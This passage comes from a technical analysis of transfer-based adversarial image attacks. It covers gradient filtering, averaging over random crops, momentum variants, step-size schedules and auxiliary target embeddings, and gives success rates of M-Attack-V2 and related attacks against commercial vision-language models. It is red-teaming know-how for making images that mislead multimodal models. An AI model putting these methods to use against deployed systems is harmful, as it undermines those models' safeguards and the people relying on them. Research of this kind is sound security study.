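The decline at high exponents is consistent with the filter starting to remove useful signal. The low result at 0.5 is harder to explain, because the weakest filter's result should fall between those of no filter and a moderate one. It may be random variation, in which case the peak at 1.5 is also uncertain. The six victim models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models on which the filter later helped in the ablation, but not Gemini 3 Flash. The default strength may therefore suit the models the researchers used to choose it.

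Other smooth filters also helped. One that still keeps a third of the highest frequencies reached 66.8%, so the attack does not depend on removing them completely. Keeping only the strongest coefficients in each frequency band did worse than no filter, at 58.2%.

When Yuan and colleagues blurred the finished images as a defence, using a Gaussian only half a pixel wide, the attack succeeded 29% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% on GPT-5.4. Such a slight blur should do little harm if the part of the attack that transfers lies mainly in low frequencies. One possible reason for the drop is that the sign step comes after the filter and turns a smooth gradient into equal steps up and down with sharp borders between them, which restores some high frequencies. However, JPEG compression also discards fine detail, and with that defence the attack still succeeded 80% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6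 and 48% on GPT-5.4.

It is also unclear whether the filter helps with a single surrogate. The main text concludes that it does because FRA-Attack did better than earlier attacks on two of three victims in one test. But that test did not include a version without the filter, and an appendix says the filter does not bring the same improvement with one surrogate.

### Why the shift argument fails for vision transformers

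A vision transformer divides a picture into a grid of patches, often squares 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Shifting the picture by even one pixel changes the contents of every patch, so with 16-pixel patches it changes all 196 tokens of a 224 by 224 picture. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, then spread the change further.

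Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on gradients in the fixed-target test mentioned earlier, which compared two source crops in the region they shared. Overlap here means the shared area divided by the total area the two crops cover. The cosine similarity between the gradients was below 0.1 once the overlap was under 0.8. Two crops 200 pixels wide have an overlap of about 0.8 when one is shifted 22 pixels sideways.

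The researchers' second cause, besides the changed tokens, is that a transformer's gradient is spiky, with a few entries much larger than the rest. A small displacement can therefore remove the similarity between two patterns of the same shape. For example, (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging each entry with its two neighbours gives (3, 3, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 3), whose similarity is 0.67. This may be why a low-pass filter can help on transformers even though the shift argument does not apply to them. FRA-Attack's surrogates are all vision transformers.

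M-Attack also resizes the crops, according to Yuan and colleagues. Two crops of different sizes then show the same object at different scales, and some of the disagreement may come from scale rather than position.

Zhao and colleagues also show gradients from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that keep a consistent pattern where two crops overlap. This gradient moves with the picture, so shifting it back and averaging would produce no blur. The transformer's gradient changes to a largely unrelated pattern between crops. Neither network behaves as the derivation of the blur assumes, so an attacker who wants the true average over shifted or cropped copies of an image must compute the gradients of several copies.

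### Averaging the gradients of several views

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2021) introduced an early attack of this kind in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Gradient Refining*. Earlier attacks had applied one random transformation to the image at each step, such as resizing it and padding the border. Wang and colleagues noticed that a single random transformation sometimes gives a misleading gradient, which weakens the attack. Their method makes several randomly transformed copies of the current image, computes a gradient for each and follows the average.

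The experiments used a ResNet-101 as the surrogate and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16 and eight steps. The success rate on three victim models rose with the number of copies and levelled off after 11. The table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | One copy per step | 11 copies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| With blurred gradients | 60.2% | 69.3% |
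| With blurred gradients and momentum | 76.1% | 82.1% |

The attacks with 11 copies computed 88 gradients per image and the others computed only eight, so the comparison does not show whether averaging is the best use of the extra computation.

Averaging added 2.6 percentage points without the blur and 9.1 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the blur magnifies the randomness, leaving more for averaging to correct, but it seems more likely that both operations reduce noise and that their effects multiply. If a pixel's mean gradient is 2% of the noise's standard deviation, the Gaussian formula given earlier implies that its sign is correct 50.8% of the time. Averaging 11 copies raises this to 52.6%, and a blur that cuts the noise to a third raises it to 52.4%. Together they raise it to 57.9%, a gain about twice the sum of the separate gains.

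Multi-crop alignment, the part of M-Attack-V2 that averages source crops, applies the same idea to vision-language models. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ random crops of the current adversarial image.
2. Pass each crop through every surrogate encoder and measure how well its features match the reference embeddings for that step.
3. Trace each of these losses back to the pixels of the full image. A crop contributes nothing to the pixels outside it.
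4. Average the gradients over all crops and encoders.
5. Update the image and keep it within the budget.

Suppose a pixel lies inside three of four crops, and those three give gradients of +6, −3 and +3 at that pixel. The fourth crop contributes 0, so the average over all four is +1.5. An attack that drew only the fourth crop would get no information about the pixel.

The similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero in M-Attack to about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2. Zhao and colleagues also found that the surrogate loss improved faster with ten crops than with one, and somewhat faster still with 100. According to the variance bound discussed earlier, the gains should shrink as crops are added.

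The evidence from victim models is weaker. The rise of eight percentage points on GPT-6 Astra between 5 and 40 crops, mentioned earlier, is hard to interpret because it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same attack. The paper reports several results for M-Attack-V2 with ten crops and the same stated settings, and they range from 60% to 69% on this model and from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna. Some variation is unavoidable because the victims' answers are partly random and another language model judges them. GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar rise, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but its results with ten crops also ranged from 61% to 69%.

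More crops also require more computation per step, which Zhao and colleagues estimate grows in proportion to $K$. By their formula, ten crops with two auxiliary target images require about 17 times as much arithmetic per step as M-Attack with the same surrogates. Running time can increase much less because a graphics processor handles many crops in parallel. With two crops, M-Attack-V2 took 24.1 seconds per image and M-Attack took 22.0, although the formula predicts more than three times the work. The paper gives no timing for ten crops.

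The extra computation per step affects the earlier comparison of step counts, in which M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500. At ten crops per step, M-Attack-V2 uses 1,000 crops in 100 steps, twice as many as M-Attack uses in 500, so it needed fewer updates but not less computation.

### Why attackers keep random views

An attacker could avoid the noise from random crops by using the whole image at every step. Attackers use random views anyway because the views change the mean gradient $\mu$ as well as the variance.

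Without crops, $\mu$ is the gradient of the match between one view of the image and the target, so the attack can succeed on the surrogate through a pattern that works at only one size and one position on the patch grid. With crops, $\mu$ is the gradient of the average match over many sizes and positions. A pattern that works in only one of them adds little to this average, so the attack favours changes that work in most of them. These changes are more likely to still work if the victim resizes the image or divides it into different patches.

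Accepting more variance for less bias is worthwhile when it lowers the total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose the whole-image gradient has a squared bias of 0.9 and no variance, while random crops have a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1 per crop. The total error is 0.9 for the whole image, 1.5 for one crop and 0.6 for an average of ten independent crops. The attacker must average at least three crops to do better than the whole image. With more crops, the error approaches 0.5, because averaging removes the variance but leaves the crops' lower bias unchanged.

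Sharma and colleagues observed this pattern in their targeted attacks. They randomly resized and padded the image at every step and varied the number of steps. More steps give random errors more chances to cancel. The adversarially trained network in the table was one of the surrogates.

| Attack | Steps | Success on adversarially trained surrogate | Success on NASNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed view | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.52% |
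| Random views | 10 | 17.9% | 0.86% |
| Random views | 100 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| Random views | 500 | 82.2% | 50.3% |
| Random views | 1,000 | 91.7% | 71.5% |

After ten steps, random views had mostly done harm, since success on the surrogate was far below the 87.4% that the momentum attack had reached with a fixed view by then. After 1,000 steps, the attack with random views did slightly worse on the surrogate than the one with a fixed view, but it transferred to NASNet on 71.5% of images, compared with 0.52% for the fixed view. Both attacks took the same number of steps, so the difference in transfer must come from the views. Less noise cannot explain it, because the fixed view had no noise from random transformations.

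Comparisons on vision-language models also favor cropping, but they isolate its effect less well. In tests by Zhao and colleagues against GPT-6 Astra, AttackVLM, which matches whole images, succeeded on at most 2% of image pairs, while M-Attack, which uses crops, succeeded on 40%. M-Attack also used several surrogate models while AttackVLM used one at a time, so the share of the difference due to cropping is unknown.

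Sharma and colleagues also tried adding a harsher transformation, which deletes a tenth of the pixels at random and fills the gaps by smoothing. They could not get an attack to work with it, and suggest that its outputs may have varied too much to optimize over.

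## Momentum and step size

Averaging over crops or neighbours multiplies the computation needed for each step. Momentum instead reuses gradients from earlier steps, so it needs no extra gradient computations. The drawback is that the attacker computed those gradients on earlier versions of the image. Momentum also leaves the step size unchanged, and a constant step size may be one reason attacks often transfer worse when they run for longer.

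### Adding up past gradients

Dong and colleagues brought momentum, a standard technique in network training, into transfer attacks. Their momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running sum of gradients, $g_t$, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

In this subsection, $\mu$ is the decay factor, which sets how quickly old gradients lose influence, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps, so an attack with a budget of 16 and ten steps changes each pixel value by 1.6 per step. When $\mu = 0$, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM.

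MI-FGSM divides each step's gradient by its total size, the sum of its absolute values, so that every step's gradient has the same overall weight. Dong and colleagues added this division because the scale of the gradient varied from step to step. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +0.02, +0.03 and −0.4 in three successive steps, while the gradient's average absolute value across the image is 0.01, 0.01 and 0.2. The plain sum for that pixel is −0.35, so the third step alone decides the direction. Dividing each gradient by that step's average gives +2, +3 and −2, which add up to +3. Dividing by the total instead of the average, as MI-FGSM does, rescales this sum but doesn't change its sign.

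Dong and colleagues varied the decay factor from 0 to 2 in ten-step attacks. Success against victim models peaked at about 1, where the running sum weights all the gradients so far equally. Above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones, and at 2 the first of ten gradients carries about half of the total weight.

The table compares the three attacks with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The last column gives results for a victim trained partly on adversarial examples.

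| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both computed ten gradients per image, so the improvement did not require extra computation.

In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, Wang, Yan and Wei (2022) compared momentum with averaging inside each step. Their "spatial momentum" averages the gradient over 12 randomly padded and resized copies of the image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they measured the following success rates.

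| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 21.9% | 13.2% |
| Averaging over copies | 12 | 53.8% | 34.2% |
| Momentum | 1 | 47.9% | 30.7% |
| Both | 12 | 76.1% | 61.6% |

Momentum gave most of the improvement that came from averaging gradients over 12 random copies, with a twelfth of the computation. The two also worked well together, perhaps because the random copies change the mean gradient as well as reducing its noise.

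### How much noise momentum removes

Many attacks use an exponential moving average instead of a sum:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is now the gradient at step $t$ and $\beta$ is the decay. Substituting the same formula for $m_{t-1}$, then for $m_{t-2}$ and so on, gives

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\big(g_t + \beta g_{t-1} + \beta^2 g_{t-2} + \dots\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. If each gradient has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights:

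$$\mathrm{Var}(m_t) = (1-\beta)^2\big(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \dots\big)\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$$

For $\beta = 0.9$, the moving average has a noise variance of $(0.1/1.9)\,\sigma^2 = \sigma^2/19$, the same as an ordinary average of 19 gradients.

This value applies only after many steps, because the history is too short early in an attack. Once the attacker rescales its weights to add up to 1, the moving average is equivalent to averaging 4.9 gradients after five steps, 9.2 after ten, and 14.9 after 20.

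Momentum can also reduce noise that averaging over crops does not remove. In the earlier example, ten crops with a shared target left a variance of 0.08 from the crops and 0.2 from the target. Each step draws a new target, so a moving average over steps divides both parts by 19, leaving about 0.015. Using 190 crops in a single step would leave 0.204, because all the crops would share one target.

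### The cost of old gradients

The calculation assumes that the mean gradient stays constant while the image moves. If the gradient changes, the moving average lags behind it. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average age of the gradients, weighted by their influence, is $\beta/(1-\beta) = 9$ steps. If a pixel's mean gradient falls steadily and turns negative, the moving average keeps pushing the pixel upwards for about nine more steps.

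This lag is a form of bias, so the best decay balances bias against variance. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the mean gradient changes by 0.02 per step.

| Decay | Average lag | Squared bias from lag | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 step | 0.0004 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| 0.95 | 19 steps | 0.144 | 0.026 | 0.170 |
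| 0.99 | 99 steps | 3.92 | 0.005 | 3.93 |

A faster-changing gradient would favour a smaller decay, and noisier gradients a larger one.

Old gradients may be less harmful than their age suggests, because at M-Attack-V2's step size of 1.275, a pixel value can move at most 11.5 in nine steps. Attacks that average over neighbours deliberately sample at similar or greater distances. Momentum therefore also smooths the loss to some extent, using points along the attack's path instead of random neighbours.

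### Why steadier updates are weak evidence

Dong and colleagues found that successive updates were more similar with momentum than without it, on average over 1,000 images. They suggest that the steadier direction carries the image past small, exceptional regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake.

However, momentum would raise this similarity even if the gradients contained no useful signal. The running sums at steps 9 and 10 share nine gradients. If all the gradients were independent random vectors of equal length and the decay factor were 1, the cosine between the two sums would be $\sqrt{9/10}$, or 0.95. Taking signs would reduce this to about 0.80, which is still high. The measurement confirms that momentum makes the updates steadier, but it does not show that they point in a better direction.

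Averaging over copies within each step does not have this problem, because successive steps share no gradients. Wang, Yan and Wei found that this averaging also made successive steps more similar, which is better evidence that the gradients have a common component.

### Looking ahead

*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced NI-FGSM, which partly corrects for the age of the stored gradients. Before computing a new gradient, the attacker moves the image temporarily in the direction of the running sum:

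$$x_t^{look} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

The attacker computes the gradient at this look-ahead point, adds it to the sum as in MI-FGSM, and then takes a sign step from $x_t$. In ordinary Nesterov momentum, the look-ahead point is where the stored momentum alone would carry the image. If that point lies beyond a peak, the new gradient points backwards and corrects the overshoot before it happens. This reasoning applies less well with a sign step, because the look-ahead shifts a pixel with a large running sum a long way, but the actual step still moves it only by $\alpha$.

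The effect of the look-ahead also depends on how the attacker scales the gradients. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so if the attacker divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, as the formula states, the look-ahead moves a typical pixel value by less than a thousandth of one brightness level. The look-ahead can make a noticeable difference only if the attacker divides by the average absolute value instead.

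NI-FGSM needs no more gradients than MI-FGSM. In the tests by Wang, Yan and Wei, it succeeded on 54.3% of images against Inception-ResNet-v2, slightly more than the average over 12 copies without momentum.

### Starting with a history

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, addressed the lack of history in the first steps. A ten-step attack takes its first step on a single gradient and its second on two, so a large share of the attack relies on poor averages. Their method runs a short trial attack first:

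1. Take five momentum steps from the original image, each ten times the normal length.
2. Discard the altered image but keep the running sum.
3. Start the real attack from the original image with this sum in place of zero.

With a budget of 16 and ten real steps, each trial step is as long as the whole budget, so the trial collects gradients at widely separated points. With a decay factor of 1, the trial's five gradients still make up a third of the running sum at the last step.

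The table gives success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 44.4% | 34.7% | 14.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 52.1% | 42.6% | 13.7% |
| MI-FGSM with initialisation | 15 | 54.1% | 43.8% | 14.3% |
| NI-FGSM with initialisation | 15 | 58.7% | 47.5% | 13.4% |

Both methods helped against ordinary victim models but not against the adversarially trained one. However, initialisation raised the success rate against that model from 64.1% to 74.9% when the attack also used transformed copies of the image and blurred gradients.

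Wang, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the extra steps alone explain the improvement. They ran this stronger attack with five long steps followed by ten normal ones, without resetting the image. Its average success rate over seven models, including the surrogate, was 68.1%, compared with 81.3% for initialisation, which used the same number of steps but reset the image. The two rates were nearly equal on ResNet-101, at 87.5% and 87.6%, and differed most on adversarially trained models. The long steps gathered useful gradients but left the image at a worse starting point for the normal steps, so resetting it helped.

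Their explanation of why initialisation works is less convincing. They found that the cosine similarity between accumulated gradients was nearly 0.3 lower for steps 1 and 3 than for steps 8 and 10. Initialisation reduced this gap to less than 0.1, which they interpret as better convergence. But sums of pure noise would give almost the same gaps. Without initialisation, the expected similarities are $\sqrt{1/3} = 0.58$ and $\sqrt{8/10} = 0.89$, a gap of 0.32. With five more gradients in every sum, they become $\sqrt{6/8} = 0.87$ and $\sqrt{13/15} = 0.93$, a gap of 0.06.

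The length of the trial steps is more informative. Success rose substantially as Wang, Chen and colleagues lengthened them, then levelled off. This suggests that a longer history isn't all that matters, because short trial steps should then have worked about as well. Long trial steps probably help in the same way as averaging over distant neighbours, by changing the mean gradient as well as reducing the noise.

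### Patch Momentum

The paper that introduced NI-FGSM suggested that Adam might also make a strong attack, and M-Attack-V2 later adopted that optimizer. Zhao and colleagues call their version of momentum Patch Momentum because the stored gradients come from different crops. Gradients from earlier crops can still change a pixel that no current crop covers.

Patch Momentum keeps two moving averages for every pixel value, one of the gradient and one of its square:

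$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

The decays are 0.9 and 0.99. After rescaling both averages to correct for the short history at the start, the attacker moves each value by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \eta}$$

where the hats mark the rescaled averages and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The second average, called the second moment, keeps a few large entries from dominating the update, which matters for the spiky gradients of vision transformers. Adam also shortens the step where the gradient is mostly noise. If a pixel's gradient is always +3, both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are 3 and the pixel moves by the full $\alpha$. If the gradient is pure noise with a standard deviation of 3, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is still about 3, but $\hat m$ has a typical size of only $3/\sqrt{19}$, so the pixel moves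 by about $0.23\alpha$. A sign step would move it by $\alpha$ in a random direction.

Zhao and colleagues compared three update rules within M-Attack-V2 on older victim models.

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the current gradient | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| Sign of the running sum | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Adam did best on all three, while momentum with a sign step helped only on Claude 3.7. Adam's second moment may therefore matter more here than averaging over time, although differences of two or three points are too small to interpret.

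The momentum decay had little effect. When Zhao and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 1.2, success rates on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 58% and 71%, about the same spread as between runs with identical settings. By the variance formula, a decay of 0.2 reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.5 gradients, compared with 19 for a decay of 0.9. If noise between steps were still the main obstacle, this roughly thirteenfold difference in variance should have been visible in the success rates.

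One reason momentum may help little over many steps is that the image already adds up the updates. If each step were proportional to the gradient, 300 small steps would average out much of the noise on their own, and momentum would only delay each gradient's effect. Momentum matters more with sign steps, because it averages the gradients before the sign function discards their sizes. It also matters more in a ten-step attack, where few later steps can correct a bad one.

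### Longer attacks that transfer worse

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, ran I-FGSM with different numbers of steps, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the victim and a perturbation budget of 16. The attack succeeded on 37.1% of images with two steps but on only 15.5% with 20. MI-FGSM also got worse with more steps, although momentum made it more stable.

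Ordinary photographs contain no random crops, so each gradient in this test is exact for the current image, and averaging over random draws would not apply. Tao and colleagues instead blame the step size. Since the sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, they rewrite the I-FGSM update for pixel value $i$ as

$$x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} + \frac{\alpha}{|g_{t,i}|}\; g_{t,i}$$

where $g_{t,i}$ is the gradient at that value. This looks like ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size, $\alpha/|g_{t,i}|$, for each value. With $\alpha = 1.6$, the step size is 4 when the gradient is 0.4 and 400 when it is 0.004. Near a peak the gradient approaches zero and the step size grows without limit, whereas standard convergence proofs require it to shrink.

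The pixel moves by 1.6 in both cases. The rewriting shows only that a sign step does not shrink where an ordinary gradient step would. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel value has risen by 5. Steps of 1.6 take it to 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4, after which it alternates between 4.8 and 6.4 indefinitely. Steps that shrink over time would bring it closer to 5.

Constant steps work well when the loss keeps rising up to the edge of the budget, because clipping holds the pixel there. They cause problems only where the best value lies inside the budget or the gradient keeps changing sign.

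### Decreasing the steps

Tao and colleagues' remedy, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), allows each pixel's step size to fall but never to rise. Their main version replaces the sign step in MI-FGSM. With $m_{t,i}$ for the running sum of normalised gradients, the rule is

$$d_{t,i} = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{|m_{t,i}|},\, d_{t-1,i}\right), \qquad x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} + \alpha_t\, d_{t,i}\, m_{t,i}$$

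with $d_{0,i} = 1$ and clipping to the budget as usual. The idea comes from AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that prevents the second moment from shrinking. In effect, the rule divides the running sum by the largest size it has reached so far, or by 1 if it has never exceeded 1. The table follows one pixel with $\alpha_t = 1.6$.

| Step | Running sum | Largest size so far | MI-FGSM moves the pixel by | MDCS moves it by |
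|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 2 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +4 | 4 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

A pixel takes a full step while its running sum is growing and a smaller step when the sum weakens. This restores some of the information about gradient size that the sign function discards, so weak, unreliable gradients do less damage. Like the Nesterov look-ahead, the rule works only if the attacker divides gradients by their average size, because dividing by their total size would make the running sums, and hence the steps, far too small.

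Tao and colleagues prove that the method converges. If $x^*$ is the image with the highest surrogate loss within the budget and $\bar x_T$ is the average of the images from all $T$ steps, then

$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x_T) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

Taking four times as many steps therefore halves the guaranteed gap. The proof assumes that $\alpha_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$, that momentum fades over time, and that the loss is concave. A concave loss curves downwards everywhere, so an attack that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

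Tao and colleagues call local concavity a mild assumption because the perturbation budget is small and a successful attack ends at a higher loss than it started from. But a loss can rise without being concave. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is convex in the class scores. In a ReLU network, these scores are piecewise linear in the image, so the loss is also convex in the image within each piece. It can bend downwards only where the image crosses from one piece to another.

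The algorithm in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It keeps $\alpha_t$ constant, stops after ten steps and uses the last image instead of the average. The constant in the bound grows with the number of pixel values, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful after ten steps even for a concave loss.

The method does improve transfer in most tests. The table shows its effect on MI-FGSM and on MEF, the flatness-seeking attack described earlier, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last two victims are vision transformers.

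| Victim | MI-FGSM | With MDCS | MEF | With MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer VGG | 59.4% | 67.2% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.3% | 41.3% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| ViT-B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| PiT-B | 23.1% | 23.3% | 81.1% | 78.8% |

MDCS raised MI-FGSM's success by five to eight points on the convolutional victims but barely on the transformers, and it made MEF worse on both transformers. Against most defended victims, it changed MI-FGSM's success by less than two points. Gains were larger in attacks on image-text retrieval, where a model must match pictures with captions. With a convolutional CLIP model as the surrogate, MDCS raised one attack's success on another retrieval model from 25.2% to 33.4%.

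These comparisons do not isolate the effect of decreasing steps. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha_t$ to between two and four times MI-FGSM's step size, so their steps start out longer. Success on Inception-v3 rose with this multiplier and levelled off at about 47% once it exceeded 2, whereas success for the same pair of models was 41.3% in the main comparison. MI-FGSM with longer steps would have been a fairer baseline.

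### Convergence, overfitting and the size of the change

A perfect optimizer would find the image with the highest loss on the surrogate, but it could not reduce the bias between surrogate and victim. If the victim's loss peaks after two steps while the surrogate's continues to rise, an attack that converges will end at an image less effective against the victim than the one from step two.

This suggests that the fall from 37.1% to 15.5% may come from overfitting, with later steps exploiting details of the surrogate that the victim does not share. Dong and colleagues explain I-FGSM's decline this way. Tao and colleagues compare losses on the surrogate and the victim, and also report overfitting in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. In their results, AutoAttack, a combination of attacks for measuring a model's robustness, fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.5% of images but Inception-v3 on only 13.9%,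 less than I-FGSM's 18.5%.

Decreasing step sizes could help even if overfitting is the cause, because they leave the image close to where the early gradients put it, much as stopping early would. Better transfer with MDCS is therefore compatible with either explanation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, tested decreasing steps more directly. I-FGSM misled their surrogate, a ResNet-18, on every image after two steps, but it transferred worse with four or five steps than with one. They argue that gradients near the original image transfer better than those further away. They then tried four decreasing schedules whose steps added up to the budget. These raised average success on victims by only 2.7 to 3.0 points, and one-step FGSM still transferred better. The small gain suggests that constant steps were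 not the main reason transfer got worse.

A third explanation is that attacks with more steps change the image less. When the step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, a pixel uses its full budget only if every step has the same sign. If the signs were random, a pixel with a budget of 16 would typically end 11.3 from its starting value after two steps, but only 3.6 away after 20. The signs of real gradients agree more often than random ones, but attacks with more steps still change the image less. Dong and colleagues mention that momentum may work because it makes the signs steadier, which produces a larger overall change.

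One of Zhang and colleagues' schedules supports this explanation. Its steps shrink exponentially, and because the first uses about 63% of the budget, more than all the others combined, later steps can shrink a pixel's change but not reverse it. Every pixel therefore ends up changed in the same direction as in FGSM, yet the attack transferred less well than FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full budget.

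Small steps have a similar effect on vision-language attacks. With 300 steps, M-Attack succeeded on 46% of image pairs against Gemini 3.8 Flash at a step size of 0.25, but on 86% to 87% at step sizes of 1 or more. If the steps were random, 300 steps of 0.25 would typically move a pixel only 4.3 from its starting value. M-Attack-V2, whose gradients agree more from step to step, still succeeded on 90% at a step size of 0.25.

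However, the size of the change does not fully explain how well an attack transfers. FGSM uses the full budget at almost every pixel, but it transferred much worse than MI-FGSM in Dong and colleagues' tests. More steps do not always hurt transfer, either. In the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, an ordinary attack transferred somewhat better with 100 steps than with five.

Zhang and colleagues instead recommend lengthening the steps over time. Their method keeps two copies of the image. The first follows its own gradient, and its short early steps collect many gradients near the original image. The second, which becomes the adversarial image, moves by the sign of the average of all gradients collected so far. This raised I-FGSM's success rate by at least 15.7 points and MI-FGSM's by at least 5.5. The smaller gain for MI-FGSM makes sense because momentum already averages past gradients.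 Among the increasing schedules they tried, logarithmic steps, which change the least over most of the attack, worked best and exponential ones worst. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from averaging gradients near the original image, and little from lengthening the steps.

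## Smoothing the target

Crop averaging, momentum and smaller steps address noise in how the surrogate encodes the altered image. Randomly cropping the target image can add a second source of noise to a targeted attack on a vision-language model, because the reference embedding changes with each crop.

### Cropping the source and cropping the target

M-Attack crops both the source and target images at every step. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two crops have different effects. Cropping the source changes how the encoder sees the perturbation and which pixels receive a gradient. Cropping the target only changes the vector that the attack tries to match, because the attack computes no gradient through the target image.

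Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a beach. The embedding of a crop around the dog represents a dog, but the embedding of a corner crop may represent only sand, and the attacker then uses a step to make the source image resemble sand. M-Attack alternates between drastic crops and the unaltered target.

With cosine similarity, the effect of the target is easy to analyse. Let $z$ be the feature vector of a source crop and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the embeddings of $m$ target views, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is their dot product, so

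$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z\cdot y_i = z\cdot\bar y, \qquad \bar y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i$$

Matching a source crop to several target views is the same as matching it to the average of their embeddings. This average changes less from step to step than a single embedding does. Adding target views also takes fairly little computation, because each one needs only a forward pass through the encoder, while each extra source crop also needs a backward pass.

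Source crops cause most of the disagreement between M-Attack's successive gradients, so target noise matters mainly once the attacker averages over several source crops.

### Auxiliary targets in M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing target crops. A drastic crop may no longer show what the target image is about, while a mild one barely changes the embedding and gives the attack little new information. Their remedy, auxiliary target alignment, gets its variety from other pictures:

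1. Before the attack, search a collection of photographs for the $P$ images whose embeddings are most similar to the target's.
2. At each step, transform the target and these auxiliary images mildly, with a crop that keeps at least 90% of the picture, a horizontal flip half the time and a rotation of up to 15 degrees.
3. Match every source crop to the target and, with a lower weight, to the auxiliary images.

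For $K$ source crops, the attack maximizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathrm{CS}\big(f(T_k(x)), y_0\big) + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathrm{CS}\big(f(T_k(x)), y_p\big)\Big]$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding of the transformed target, $y_p$ is that of auxiliary image $p$, and $\lambda$ is the total weight of the auxiliary images. By default $P$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, so each auxiliary image has a weight of 0.15, compared with 1 for the target.

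For embeddings of length 1, this is again the same as matching a single vector:

$$c = y_0 + \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} y_p$$

Suppose embeddings have only two entries. The target is at (1, 0), and its two neighbours are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees to either side. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the combined vector is (1.24, 0), which points in the same direction as the target. Suppose a transformation then turns the target's embedding by 30 degrees, to (0.87, 0.5), but the neighbours do not move. The combined vector becomes (1.11, 0.5), which is 24 degrees from the original target instead of 30. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be 17 degrees away.

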